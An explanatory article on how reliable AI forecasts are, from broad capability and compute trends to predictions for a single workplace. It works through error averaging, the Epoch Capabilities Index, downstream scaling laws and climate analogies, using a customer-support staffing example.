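# The reliability of AI forecasts, from broad trends to predictions for particular uses

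## What AI forecasts predict, and at what scale

An AI forecast estimates a future quantity connected with artificial intelligence, such as how many chips AI developers will buy, what score a future system will reach on a test, or how many people an office will employ once it uses AI. Research institutes, government statisticians, consultancies and crowds of amateur forecasters publish these forecasts, and companies and ministries use them to plan. The forecasts differ greatly in how much of the world they cover. They also differ in how many steps separate what the forecaster can measure today from what they are predicting.

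Suppose a staffing planner at a customer support centre with 200 agents has two forecasts. The first assumes that a broad trend in AI will continue. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that the top score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general measure of what AI models can do, has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024. The second comes from a consultant, who predicts that the centre will need 140 agents by the end of 2027 because software will answer the routine calls. Her hiring plan, lease and severance budget depend on the second forecast, but the usual advice, which draws some of its authority from climate science, is to trust the broad trend and doubt the particular prediction. To know whether that advice fits her case, she first has to work out what each forecast predicts.

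### The chain from chips to jobs

Spending on chips and electricity provides training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute, together with data and better algorithms, produces capability, or what a system can do under test conditions, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Capability allows deployment, the use of AI in products and daily work, and deployment changes output and jobs.

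*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), divides the later part of this chain into three stages. The first, capability, begins when a system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second, deployment, begins when widely used products or workflows include that ability. The third, societal transformation, begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics become large enough to measure. A footnote mentions inputs such as training compute as a possible fourth stage, but the review leaves it out of the main scheme because the same amount of compute can yield quite different capabilities and developers often don't disclose the figures.

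The stages can be far apart in time. Productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the old delays will hold for AI. In their example, a researcher predicts artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that does most economically valuable work as well as people do) by 2030, and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right. The gap was even wider in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, where the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The respondents must have allowed some of those 69 years for deployment, but part of the gap is probably an effect of the wording, and it is hard to say how much.

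For the support centre, the first weak link is the one from capability to deployment. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers score AI systems, and the ECI combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI also fits a curve for each benchmark that converts an ECI value back into an expected score, but no such curve converts it into how many refund requests a model would settle without a complaint. *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of its publications, reports that in November 2026 Kelly Hong tested six models on real tasks from the institute's own work. None of them, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the index, met the institute's standard for an employee. One small institute is a narrow sample, though the planner is also concerned with a single workplace.

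The link between deployment and jobs is even weaker. In an October 2025 survey of 321 customer service leaders by the consultancy Gartner (2026), only 20% had cut agents because of AI. Most had kept their headcount steady while serving more customers. In a later survey by Gartner (2026), 31% had made AI-driven layoffs among frontline staff or planned them through the first quarter of 2027, and 85% were adding new tasks to agents' jobs. So a call centre can automate a large share of its calls and still employ as many people as before, if it serves more customers or moves agents to harder work.

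In August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics began to rank occupations by their exposure to AI. The trade publication TechInformed reports that customer service representatives are among the 206 occupations in the highest group. Three of the ranking's five data sources compare what AI can do with the tasks or abilities each occupation involves. The other two draw on how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The ranking therefore covers capability and some deployment. A planner could easily read it as a forecast of job losses without noticing that this requires a further inference.

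### Scale is a separate question

An aggregate forecast is a forecast of a total, average or index over many systems, tasks or users; world training compute is an example, and so is the ECI. A deployment-specific forecast is a forecast of what AI will do in one occupation, industry, organisation or use. People tend to run this distinction together with position in the chain, because the aggregates they quote most often sit near the start and the specific predictions they worry about sit near the end. But every stage has both broad and narrow quantities:

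| Position in the chain | Broad quantity | Narrow quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | World training compute | Power drawn by one data centre |
| Capability | Top ECI score | One model's accuracy on a test made from one firm's past support requests |
| Deployment | Share of all firms that use AI | Share of one centre's calls that software handles |
| Effects | Revenue of all AI companies | Number of agents in one centre |

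The revenue of all AI companies (top right cell) is a broad quantity, summed over millions of customers. It still depends on what the systems can do, who adopts them and what they pay, and forecasters put it much too low for 2025. The power that one data centre will draw next year (bottom left cell) is a narrow quantity, but few steps separate it from things an analyst can already observe, such as the buildings and the grid connection. Analysts also estimate the computing capacity of single sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

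Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of six signals that people use to judge where AI is heading, and the ratings depend more on a signal's place in the chain than on its scale. Trends in compute, capital investment and the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates all rate high. Scaling laws, the regularities by which models improve with more compute and data, rate medium. Predictions of specific years and forecasts of economic impact rate low. Narrow scope cannot explain the low rating for economic impact, because gross domestic product is about as aggregate as a quantity can be. The ratings are the reviewers' judgements of how consistent and independent each signal is, and the reviewers say explicitly that they do not measure predictive accuracy. Whether the early links are easier to forecast therefore has to be judged from the track record.

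Whether a forecast is broad or specific also depends on who is using it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* projects that the number of customer service representatives will fall from 2.666 million in 2025 to 2.524 million in 2035, a loss of 5.3%. Compared with a forecast of world training compute, this is deployment-specific, since it concerns one occupation. For the planner, it is an aggregate of many workplaces, some of which will close while others grow. If she applied the percentage directly to her 200 agents, she would expect to lose ten or eleven of them over ten years, whereas the consultant forecasts a loss of 60 by the end of 2027. Both forecasts can be right, because an occupation can shrink slowly while one centre in it shrinks fast. She can't tell from the national figure whether hers is such a centre.

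### How forecasters get their numbers

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) sorts most forecasting methods into statistical ones, which rely on data, and judgmental ones, which rely on people's opinions. Readers will mostly encounter four kinds.

In **trend extrapolation**, the forecaster fits a line or curve to past measurements and extends it. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig did this with the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, and in their 1995 textbook they correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Epoch AI calls the same step a "naive forecast" when it is applied to its own measure of capability. Adding 14 points a year to the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 scored in June 2026 gives a top score of about 176 in June 2027. The method assumes that whatever drove the past trend will continue. Epoch AI's *What AI can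 currently do is not the story* also objects that most future economic gains should come from tasks AI cannot do yet, so forecasts that extend present abilities will be too low.

To build a **computed model**, a forecaster specifies how compute, money and research effort combine to produce capability, estimates each input, and calculates a date or range of dates. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model used estimates of the human brain's computing capacity and produced a median date of around 2050 for human-level AI. A great strength of such models is that readers can inspect and dispute every assumption. However, the results are sensitive to those assumptions. According to Sarma and colleagues, modest changes to the biological estimates shift the date by decades.

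In **expert surveys**, AI researchers answer a questionnaire with dates or probabilities. In a variant called the Delphi method, they then see a summary of each other's answers and respond again. The researchers know the technology well, but forecasting it is a different skill. Rewording a question can shift their median answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition of what they are predicting stays the same.

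Participants in forecasting tournaments and prediction markets forecast questions with a fixed closing date and earn points or money for accuracy. In March 2026, traders in a small play-money market on Manifold, *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, gave the highest probability, 29%, to a score between 170 and 175. The market settles on the score Epoch AI reports at the end of the year, and in November Epoch changed the statistical method behind the index. The rules let the person who settles the market adjust the scores for such a change or declare the result ambiguous. Even so, the traders were forecasting how Epoch would calculate the index as well as how capable AI models would become.

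Any of these methods can produce a conditional forecast, which predicts one thing on the assumption that another happens. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, for example, works out what would follow if present trends in the scale of AI development lasted until 2030, starting with compute, investment and energy and moving on to capabilities and their effects on scientific research. If the trends stop early, the forecast is neither right nor wrong, and anyone who quotes it without the "if" is making a different, bolder forecast. The consultant's forecast of 140 agents is also conditional, and the planner partly controls the condition because her company decides whether to buy the software. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions to decision-makers because a 20% chance of some event is of little use to them unless they know whether their choices would change it.

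### What "reliable" means

A forecast is reliable if its error is small enough for the decision at hand. If the consultant is wrong by five agents, ordinary turnover will absorb the mistake, but if he is wrong by 40, the company will have paid severance to people it must replace. Gartner predicts that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027.

Reliability also requires calibration, which means that events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. If a forecaster gives 90% ranges for a hundred different quantities, about ninety of the results should fall inside them. A forecast can meet one requirement and fail the other. A range of 50 to 200 agents would almost always contain the actual number, but it would be too wide to help anyone plan. A consultant who promised 140 agents, give or take two, would be close if the number turned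 out to be 146, but would have been far too confident.

Judging calibration requires more than one forecast, and each forecast needs a range. The occupational figures above have no ranges, though the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns in *Employment Projections* (2026) that the precision of its values does not account for long-term uncertainty, and advises readers to look at the direction and relative size of the changes. Some published ranges don't cover the uncertainty a planner needs to know about. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, but that interval covers uncertainty about an existing model's score, not how far next year's best model might fall from the trend line. Sarma and colleagues also point out that a good record on short, well-specified questions does not guarantee a good record on long, vague ones.

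### Questions to put to a forecast

The planner can ask the same questions about both of her forecasts, but the later questions make little sense until she has answered the first.

1. What quantity does the forecast concern, where in the chain does it sit, how much of the world does it cover, and on what conditions does it depend?
2. If it is a total or an average, do the errors in its parts cancel, or could they all lean the same way?
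3. Do matter and energy limit the quantity, or only people's decisions?
4. How did earlier forecasts of benchmarks, capability trends and revenue turn out?
5. How did earlier predictions for particular jobs and workplaces turn out?
6. Where several models or people have forecast the same quantity, what does the distance between their answers measure?
7. Do the forecasters disagree about facts, about definitions, or about how AI and the economy work?
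8. Which local facts would turn the broad forecast into one for this workplace?

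## When averages are easier to forecast than their parts

Averaging many forecasts cancels most of the error when their errors are unrelated, but not when they share a cause. An analyst might forecast next year's top score on each of 25 benchmarks and typically be off by 10 percentage points. If the forecasts are wrong for unrelated reasons, some will be too high and others too low, and most of the error will disappear when she averages them. But if a new training method raises nearly all the scores at once, nearly all her forecasts will be too low, and so will their average.

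### How much error an average removes

The error left in the average depends on the number of forecasts *n*, the typical size *s* of each error (strictly, its standard deviation), and the correlation *r* between any two errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average error, meaning the square of its typical size, is

**s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n**

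The formula comes from the variance of the sum of the errors, which has *n* terms of s², one for each error, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair of different errors. The average is the sum divided by *n*, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by n².

For the analyst's 25 benchmarks, *s* is 10 points. If *r* is 0, the variance is 100/25 = 4, and the average is typically off by 2 points. If *r* is 0.3, the variance is 100 × 8.2/25 = 32.8, and the average is typically off by 5.7 points, about what she would get from three independent forecasts. Adding benchmarks then barely helps:

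| Number of benchmarks | Typical error at r = 0 | At r = 0.3 | At r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| 5 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 8.4 |

Rewriting the formula as rs² + (1 − r)s²/*n* shows why. The second term is the part of the error specific to each benchmark, and it shrinks as *n* grows. The first term doesn't contain *n*, so at r = 0.3 adding more benchmarks can't bring the typical error below 5.5 points.

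The formula also assumes that the errors centre on zero and that every part has the same weight. If all 25 forecasts are biased 8 points low, the average is too, whatever the value of *r*. If one part makes up half the average and the other 24 share the rest equally, the typical error is 5.1 points even when the errors are unrelated. A forecast of a worldwide total that depends mainly on one or two companies may therefore be little more reliable than a forecast for those companies.

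The same reasoning applies to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection for customer service representatives. When one call centre loses a client to another, a forecaster who missed the move will be wrong about both centres, but the errors will cancel out in the total. If software becomes good at handling routine calls, however, it can reduce staff at thousands of centres in the same year, and the errors of a forecaster who missed that will not cancel out.

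For AI benchmarks, *r* is probably well above zero, but it is hard to estimate. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. However, these are correlations between rankings of existing models, and a forecaster who expects all the scores to rise together has already accounted for much of what they have in common. Epoch AI also notes that sparse data over a long period raises such correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

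### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The ECI is a more elaborate kind of average. The researchers who developed its method, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is only about a fifth of the possible pairs. With so many gaps, a plain average would depend heavily on which tests each model happened to take. They instead estimated an ability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope *α* for each benchmark, all at the same time. The expected score is

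**score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)**

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, while a much weaker model scores near zero and a much stronger one near 100%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Many sets of values would fit equally well (for example, one could add 5 to every ability and difficulty), so Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, and its scale has two reference points, at 130 and 150.

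The equation does not include dates or training compute. Yet when Ho and colleagues plotted the abilities of the best models against their release dates, they found a roughly straight line that rose by 0.55 units a year on their original scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

The line is so smooth partly because all the scores reflect a model's general ability. Each score also reflects the model's particular strengths and weaknesses, but these partly cancel across many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models tend to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models show roughly the reverse pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* broke the scores down statistically and found one large component common to the benchmarks. A second component,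 which separated out models that were good at agentic, multi-step tasks but weak at vision and mathematics, was only borderline significant.

Averaging can't smooth the shared factor. If that factor rises steadily, it is presumably because its causes, such as compute and algorithms, have advanced steadily. When one of them changes, the whole index moves. The reasoning models that arrived in late 2024, which work through a problem before they answer, raised scores on many benchmarks, so a straight-line forecast made that September would have been slightly too low.

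Another, simpler reason the familiar ECI trend is smooth is that it follows only the models that set a new record. A record can't fall, and if one developer has a bad year, another can take the lead. In Ho and colleagues' data, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress. A forecast for one named developer lacks this smoothing because other developers' models don't count toward it.

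Single benchmarks can behave differently from averages. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best AI system scored about 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. The foundation later reported top scores of 30% in July and 63% in early September. At 14 points a year, the ECI would rise by about 7 points over the same period.

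Steady progress in general ability can produce a jump like this if the benchmark has a steep slope. On a benchmark with a slope of 1 per ECI point, a model 5 points below the benchmark's difficulty would score 0.7%, and a model 5 points above it would score 99.3%. At 14 points a year, the best models would gain those 10 points in less than nine months. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, the same progress would raise the score only from 27% to 73%.

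It is hard to say whether this accounts for the ARC-AGI-3 result. A forecaster in March could not have estimated the benchmark's difficulty or slope well, because nearly every model was still on the flat part of the curve. Ho and colleagues warn that, for this reason, their method probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks. The result also depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% the same day with one that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context.

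### Smooth loss, uneven tasks

A similar contrast appears in the training of language models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. Its loss is low when it gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. Developers average the loss over a great many tokens, and this average follows smooth laws. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in simpler notation is

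**loss = E + A/Pᵃ + B/Tᵇ**

*P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), *T* is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the data. *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text became. A developer can fit the equation to small, cheap models and predict the loss of an expensive one before paying to train it.

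Developers and customers care more about a model's performance on downstream tasks, such as answering questions or solving mathematics problems, than about its loss, and would like to forecast those scores in the same way. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how often this is possible. They reanalysed a 2024 study in which Samir Gadre and colleagues trained models of different sizes on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted the tasks by the shape of the curve relating score to loss. On 18 of the 46 tasks (39%), the score closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss.

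The other 28 tasks were irregular. On some, models with lower loss did worse, or first improved and then declined. Others gave noisy results or no trend. On the rest, scores followed an S-curve, which is hard to extrapolate from its flat beginning. The researchers call this pattern breakthrough scaling. The 39% is a strict count, since models did improve on the breakthrough tasks and a forecaster with a better curve might have predicted some of those scores.

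In Gadre and colleagues' research, most individual tasks were irregular, but the average over tasks looked much more regular. They found a nearly straight line when they plotted the logarithm of the aggregate error against the loss, as Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) recount in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*.

Lourie, Hu and Cho also showed that the shape of a curve can depend on details of the experiment. They compared Gadre's results with those of another group on ten tasks that both had used. On Commonsense QA, a multiple-choice test, scores rose and fell in Gadre's data but followed a clean law in the other group's. The two versions of the test differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second group's data showed no trend because its models covered too narrow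 a range of losses. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, measuring the loss on computer code instead of general web text reversed which of two training collections appeared to produce better models. All this evidence comes from two existing projects, and Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge that they may have missed biases the projects share. They also limit their conclusion to current practice, since better methods might make more tasks predictable.

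### When single tasks become predictable

Krajewski and colleagues, who worked at Apple, challenged the pessimistic view in December 2025. They trained their own models, in 130 experiments that went up to 17 billion parameters, and kept the mixture of web text, code and mathematics the same throughout. They then predicted scores on twelve benchmarks directly from the training compute, without going through the loss. For models with a fixed ratio of training text to parameters, they propose

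**−log(accuracy) = A/Cᵅ**

where *C* is now the training compute, and *A* and *α* are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first adjust accuracy so that random guessing counts as zero. To see how the law behaves, suppose that ten times more compute halves the left-hand side. A model that scores 6% would then reach 25% with ten times the compute, 50% with a hundred times, 71% with a thousand times and 84% with ten thousand times. The same law produces fast progress in the middle and slow progress near the top.

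Krajewski and colleagues fitted a law relating benchmark accuracy directly to compute on smaller models, then used it to predict the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K. Each prediction was for a single benchmark, and this is accurate enough for many purposes. They also tested the usual two-step method, which predicts a form of loss from compute and then accuracy from that loss. Its average error was about three times as large. They attribute the difference to the second step amplifying errors from the first, which is a reason for caution about any forecast that combines several of the steps from chips to jobs.

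The paper reports that the law became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed from task to task. Its main test excluded models that scored less than 5 points above chance. For models trained on web text alone, the law still held for eight benchmarks of general knowledge and language, but performance on code and mathematics stayed close to chance.

The compute threshold may be partly a problem of measurement. If every small model scores zero, a forecaster has no trend to extend, even if some models are closer to success than others. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) revealed these differences by giving the models help, either the first part of a worked solution or the whole solution with some words hidden. Small models began to score above zero, and their scores rose smoothly with the amount of help. The researchers then fitted one curve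 to compute and help together and used it to predict how a large model would score with no help.

The researchers tested this method on a model that scored 25.9% on GSM8K, using only models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. With a third kind of hint, in which a stronger model influences each word of the answer, the prediction was within 3 points of the actual score. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, and adding models with up to a tenth of the large model's compute only reduced the error to 12 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The main comparison left out cases where every model scored zero or every model scored above zero, so it concentrates on the cases where ordinary scaling laws struggle most. The first two kinds of hint also require a worked solution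 to every problem, which is easier to supply for school mathematics than for a dispute with a customer.

Poor tuning can also hide a regular pattern. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues varied training settings, such as the learning rate, in models with as few as 4 million parameters. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, they could not see a usable scaling law for loss. The law became clear with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Small models are more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so researchers who tune small models lightly may conclude that no law exists.

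Most of the apparent disagreement comes from what each group held fixed and what it counted as success. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared different training collections and test setups, and counted only nearly straight lines as predictable. Krajewski and colleagues fixed the data and the training recipe, allowed an S-shaped curve, and excluded models too weak to show a trend. A later paper, *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), also reports low errors when it predicts accuracy from loss on 14 popular benchmarks. The results are compatible if many tasks are predictable within one training programme and far fewer across programmes. A developer can often stay within one programme, but the staffing planner can't count on that, because the next model her software supplier adopts may come from another company, with different data and a different recipe.

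Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on what happens when recipes do change. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, they collected scores from thousands of models that different developers had adapted for use. They estimated the score that the best-adapted models could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, rather than a typical score, and used the 98th percentile to avoid outliers. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next.

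On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models under the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, the boundary kept rising, so forecasts from the earlier models were too low. The stable results are encouraging for people who forecast single benchmarks, but most of the periods were only about three months long, and the comparison did not cover more compute than the earlier models had used. Forecasters also had no obvious way to know beforehand that the mathematics boundary would keep rising.

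### What an index leaves out

One can object that the ECI is easy to predict only because its units mean so little to a user. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI itself describes absolute ECI values as meaningless on their own and recommends comparing models instead. Forecasters therefore shouldn't express an error as a percentage of the index. An error of 5 points looks small beside a score of 160, but Epoch AI could subtract 130 from every score without changing what the index measures, and the same error would then look large beside a score of 30.

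Even the distances between scores depend partly on the equation's assumed S-curve, which determines how much ability a rise from 20% to 30% represents compared with a rise from 80% to 90%. A curve of another shape would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. The scores also depend on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues say that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

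Still, the index does contain information about performance on tasks outside it. Ho and colleagues compared their ability scores with the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. For models held out for this test, the ability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. However, METR's tasks are also tests, mostly of software work.

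The bigger difficulty is that a forecast can be nearly right about the index but wrong by a factor of several in units that people understand, such as the length of task a system can do. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Ho and colleagues extended their trend by three years, to October 2028, and their 95% interval for the annual rate implies a total gain of about 1.4 to 2.0 units, which looks fairly precise. Converted into time horizons, their forecast is 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

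Averaging can also discard information that would improve a forecast. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out that two models can have the same average loss but very different losses on individual tokens. They trained a small neural network to predict scores on 66 tasks from the early part of a training run. Given the individual token probabilities, the network had an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped law based on average loss.

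They also built one version that received only average probabilities and another that received only the earlier scores, with no loss information. On eight of the ten benchmarks with listed results, the version without loss information did better than the one with averages. The full network's 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the actual results, so its forecasts for single tasks were close to calibrated. However, it was given the first fifth of each run, which makes forecasting much easier than it would be for a model that nobody has begun to train.

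A stable average can hide movements in opposite directions. Suppose the planner's support centre gets 100 calls about password resets and 100 about billing disputes, and software settles 80% of each. After an update, it settles 90% of the resets but only 70% of the disputes. The overall rate is still 80%, so a forecast of 80% would look exactly right. But a reset takes an agent 4 minutes and a dispute takes 20. The calls left to agents took 480 minutes before the update and take 640 after it, a third more. To plan staffing, she needs a forecast for each kind of call, even though each will probably be less accurate than a forecast of the overall rate.

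## Which quantities have physical limits and which do not

Global climate forecasts do better than local ones partly because errors cancel out, and partly because conservation of energy limits how much the whole planet can warm but places much looser limits on the weather in any one region. A few of the quantities in AI forecasts have physical limits of this kind, but most don't, including some of the broadest.

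### Why global temperature is easier to predict than a heatwave

The Earth absorbs sunlight and radiates heat into space. Extra carbon dioxide reduces the outgoing heat, so the planet gains energy and warms until the two flows match again. In the simplest version of the theory, the eventual warming is

**ΔT = F/λ**

*F* is the imbalance the extra gas causes at first, in watts per square metre, and *λ* is how much more heat the planet loses for each degree it warms. If *F* is 4 and *λ* is 1.3, the planet warms by 4/1.3, or about 3 °C. Winds and ocean currents move heat but can't create it, so a forecaster can get the global figure roughly right while getting many of the winds wrong.

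Conservation of energy guarantees that the flows will balance, but it doesn't give the value of *λ*, which depends partly on clouds. If *λ* were 1, the same imbalance would cause 4 °C of warming. Shaw and Stevens, in *The other climate crisis*, point out that the early calculations were sensitive to assumptions about moisture and clouds. Even so, modellers predicted three patterns decades before anyone observed them: the lower atmosphere would warm while the upper atmosphere cooled, land would warm more than ocean, and the Arctic would warm most.

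Some of those successes are regional, so the size of the area can't explain why some climate forecasts are better than others. Shepherd (2014), in *Atmospheric circulation as a source of uncertainty in climate change projections*, instead distinguishes thermodynamics, which governs heat and moisture, from dynamics, which governs how air and water move. He argues that every aspect of climate change in which scientists have strong confidence rests on thermodynamics. Regional rainfall also depends on the movement of storms and jet streams, where small errors grow and natural swings can last for decades. In one model he discusses, a 55-year change in winter rainfall or air pressure had roughly a 30% chance of going in the opposite direction to the one expected from greenhouse gases.

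Heat extremes in Western Europe depend on both kinds of quantity. *Heat extremes in Western Europe increasing faster than simulated due to atmospheric circulation trends* (Vautard, Cattiaux and colleagues, 2023) found that between 1950 and 2022 the hottest summer day warmed by 3.4 °C for each degree of global warming. Only 4 of 273 climate simulations had a larger trend. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expected the hottest days to warm at no more than about twice the global rate anywhere. A Western European city that planned for that rate would have prepared for too little heat.

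To find out what the models had missed, Vautard and colleagues replaced each day's temperatures with those from another day with nearly the same airflow pattern, and adjusted them all to the same level of global warming. Any remaining trend had to come from changes in the airflow. This trend was about 0.8 °C per degree of global warming, mostly because winds from the south had become more common. None of the 170 simulations they could test this way had a circulation trend as large. The simulations came much closer to the rest of the observed trend, the thermodynamic part.

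Nobody yet knows whether the models respond too weakly to greenhouse gases and air pollution or whether Europe has been through an unusual natural swing. In the first case, projections of future heat are too low. *The role of atmospheric circulation changes in Western European warm season heat extremes* (Noest, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding one more year of data barely changed the trend, which was 3.3 °C. Single runs of two climate models came close to the observed trends, but the average run showed too small a trend, which fits either explanation. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* describes a later study that used hundreds of simulations from nine models and links cleaner air to more frequent stalled weather patterns over Europe. It also quotes a climate scientist who says it is wrong to claim that cleaner air is causing the heatwaves.

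Climate predictions can also be wrong for large areas. According to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Regional climate signals pose new challenges for climate science*, the eastern tropical Pacific has cooled, contrary to all the model predictions. The region is far larger than Western Europe, but its temperature also depends heavily on how air and water move. When someone cites climate science to support an AI forecast, a useful question is what limits the predicted quantity in the way that the energy balance limits global temperature.

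### How much computing a gigawatt can do

Training compute comes closest. Chips need electricity and time, and a company can't train a model on chips that nobody has made. For a single site, the number of operations is

**operations = (site power ÷ power per chip) × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips often wait for data from memory or from other chips.

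Take a site with 1 gigawatt of power, filled with the Nvidia GB200 chips that many of the largest sites have installed. Nvidia's specification for a rack of 72 works out at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip in 16-bit arithmetic. The rack draws roughly 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 per chip. With cooling, storage and a margin for peaks, 2.5 kilowatts per chip is a reasonable round figure for the whole site. If utilisation is 40% and the run lasts 100 days:

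1. 1 gigawatt ÷ 2.5 kilowatts = 400,000 chips.
2. 400,000 chips × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ = 10²¹ operations per second at full speed.
3. 40% of that is 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second.
4. 100 days are 8.64 million seconds, so the run performs about 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations.

For comparison, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations of pretraining compute to continue the trend of earlier GPT models. This site could perform that many operations in 29 days.

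An analyst can look up or measure most of these inputs, but errors in them multiply. If the true power, chip efficiency and utilisation are each 25% higher than she assumed, her estimate is too low by a factor of almost two (1.25³ = 1.95). The error is limited, though, because even with perfect utilisation this site could perform at most 8.6 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, unless the developer switched to less precise arithmetic, which runs faster on the same chips.

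For later years, the forecaster also has to predict how many sites and chips there will be. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated separately how large a training run each constraint would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Largest feasible training run, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power at one site of 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
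| Power across several linked sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |

They expected shortages of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors, to limit chip production more than processor manufacturing would. Taking the constraints together, they judged a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations feasible. That is far more operations per gigawatt than in the example above, because they allowed for better chips, less precise arithmetic and longer runs.

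The ranges are wide even though the study concerns physical inputs, partly because of construction time. Epoch AI later found that builders can finish a gigawatt site in two years or less. Sites that already exist or are under construction therefore set a fairly hard ceiling for a forecast one year ahead. The limit five years ahead depends on investment in sites that nobody has ordered yet.

Training text may also run short. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up all high-quality public text written by people between 2026 and 2032. This limit is less strict than the limit on electricity, because developers can generate synthetic text or train models by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. It is still unclear how well these substitutes work.

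### A ceiling is not a forecast

Companies can always use less compute than they have. Each new generation of GPT models used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before, until GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI has not published exact figures. A physical limit can't have caused this drop, since OpenAI had already completed the larger training run.

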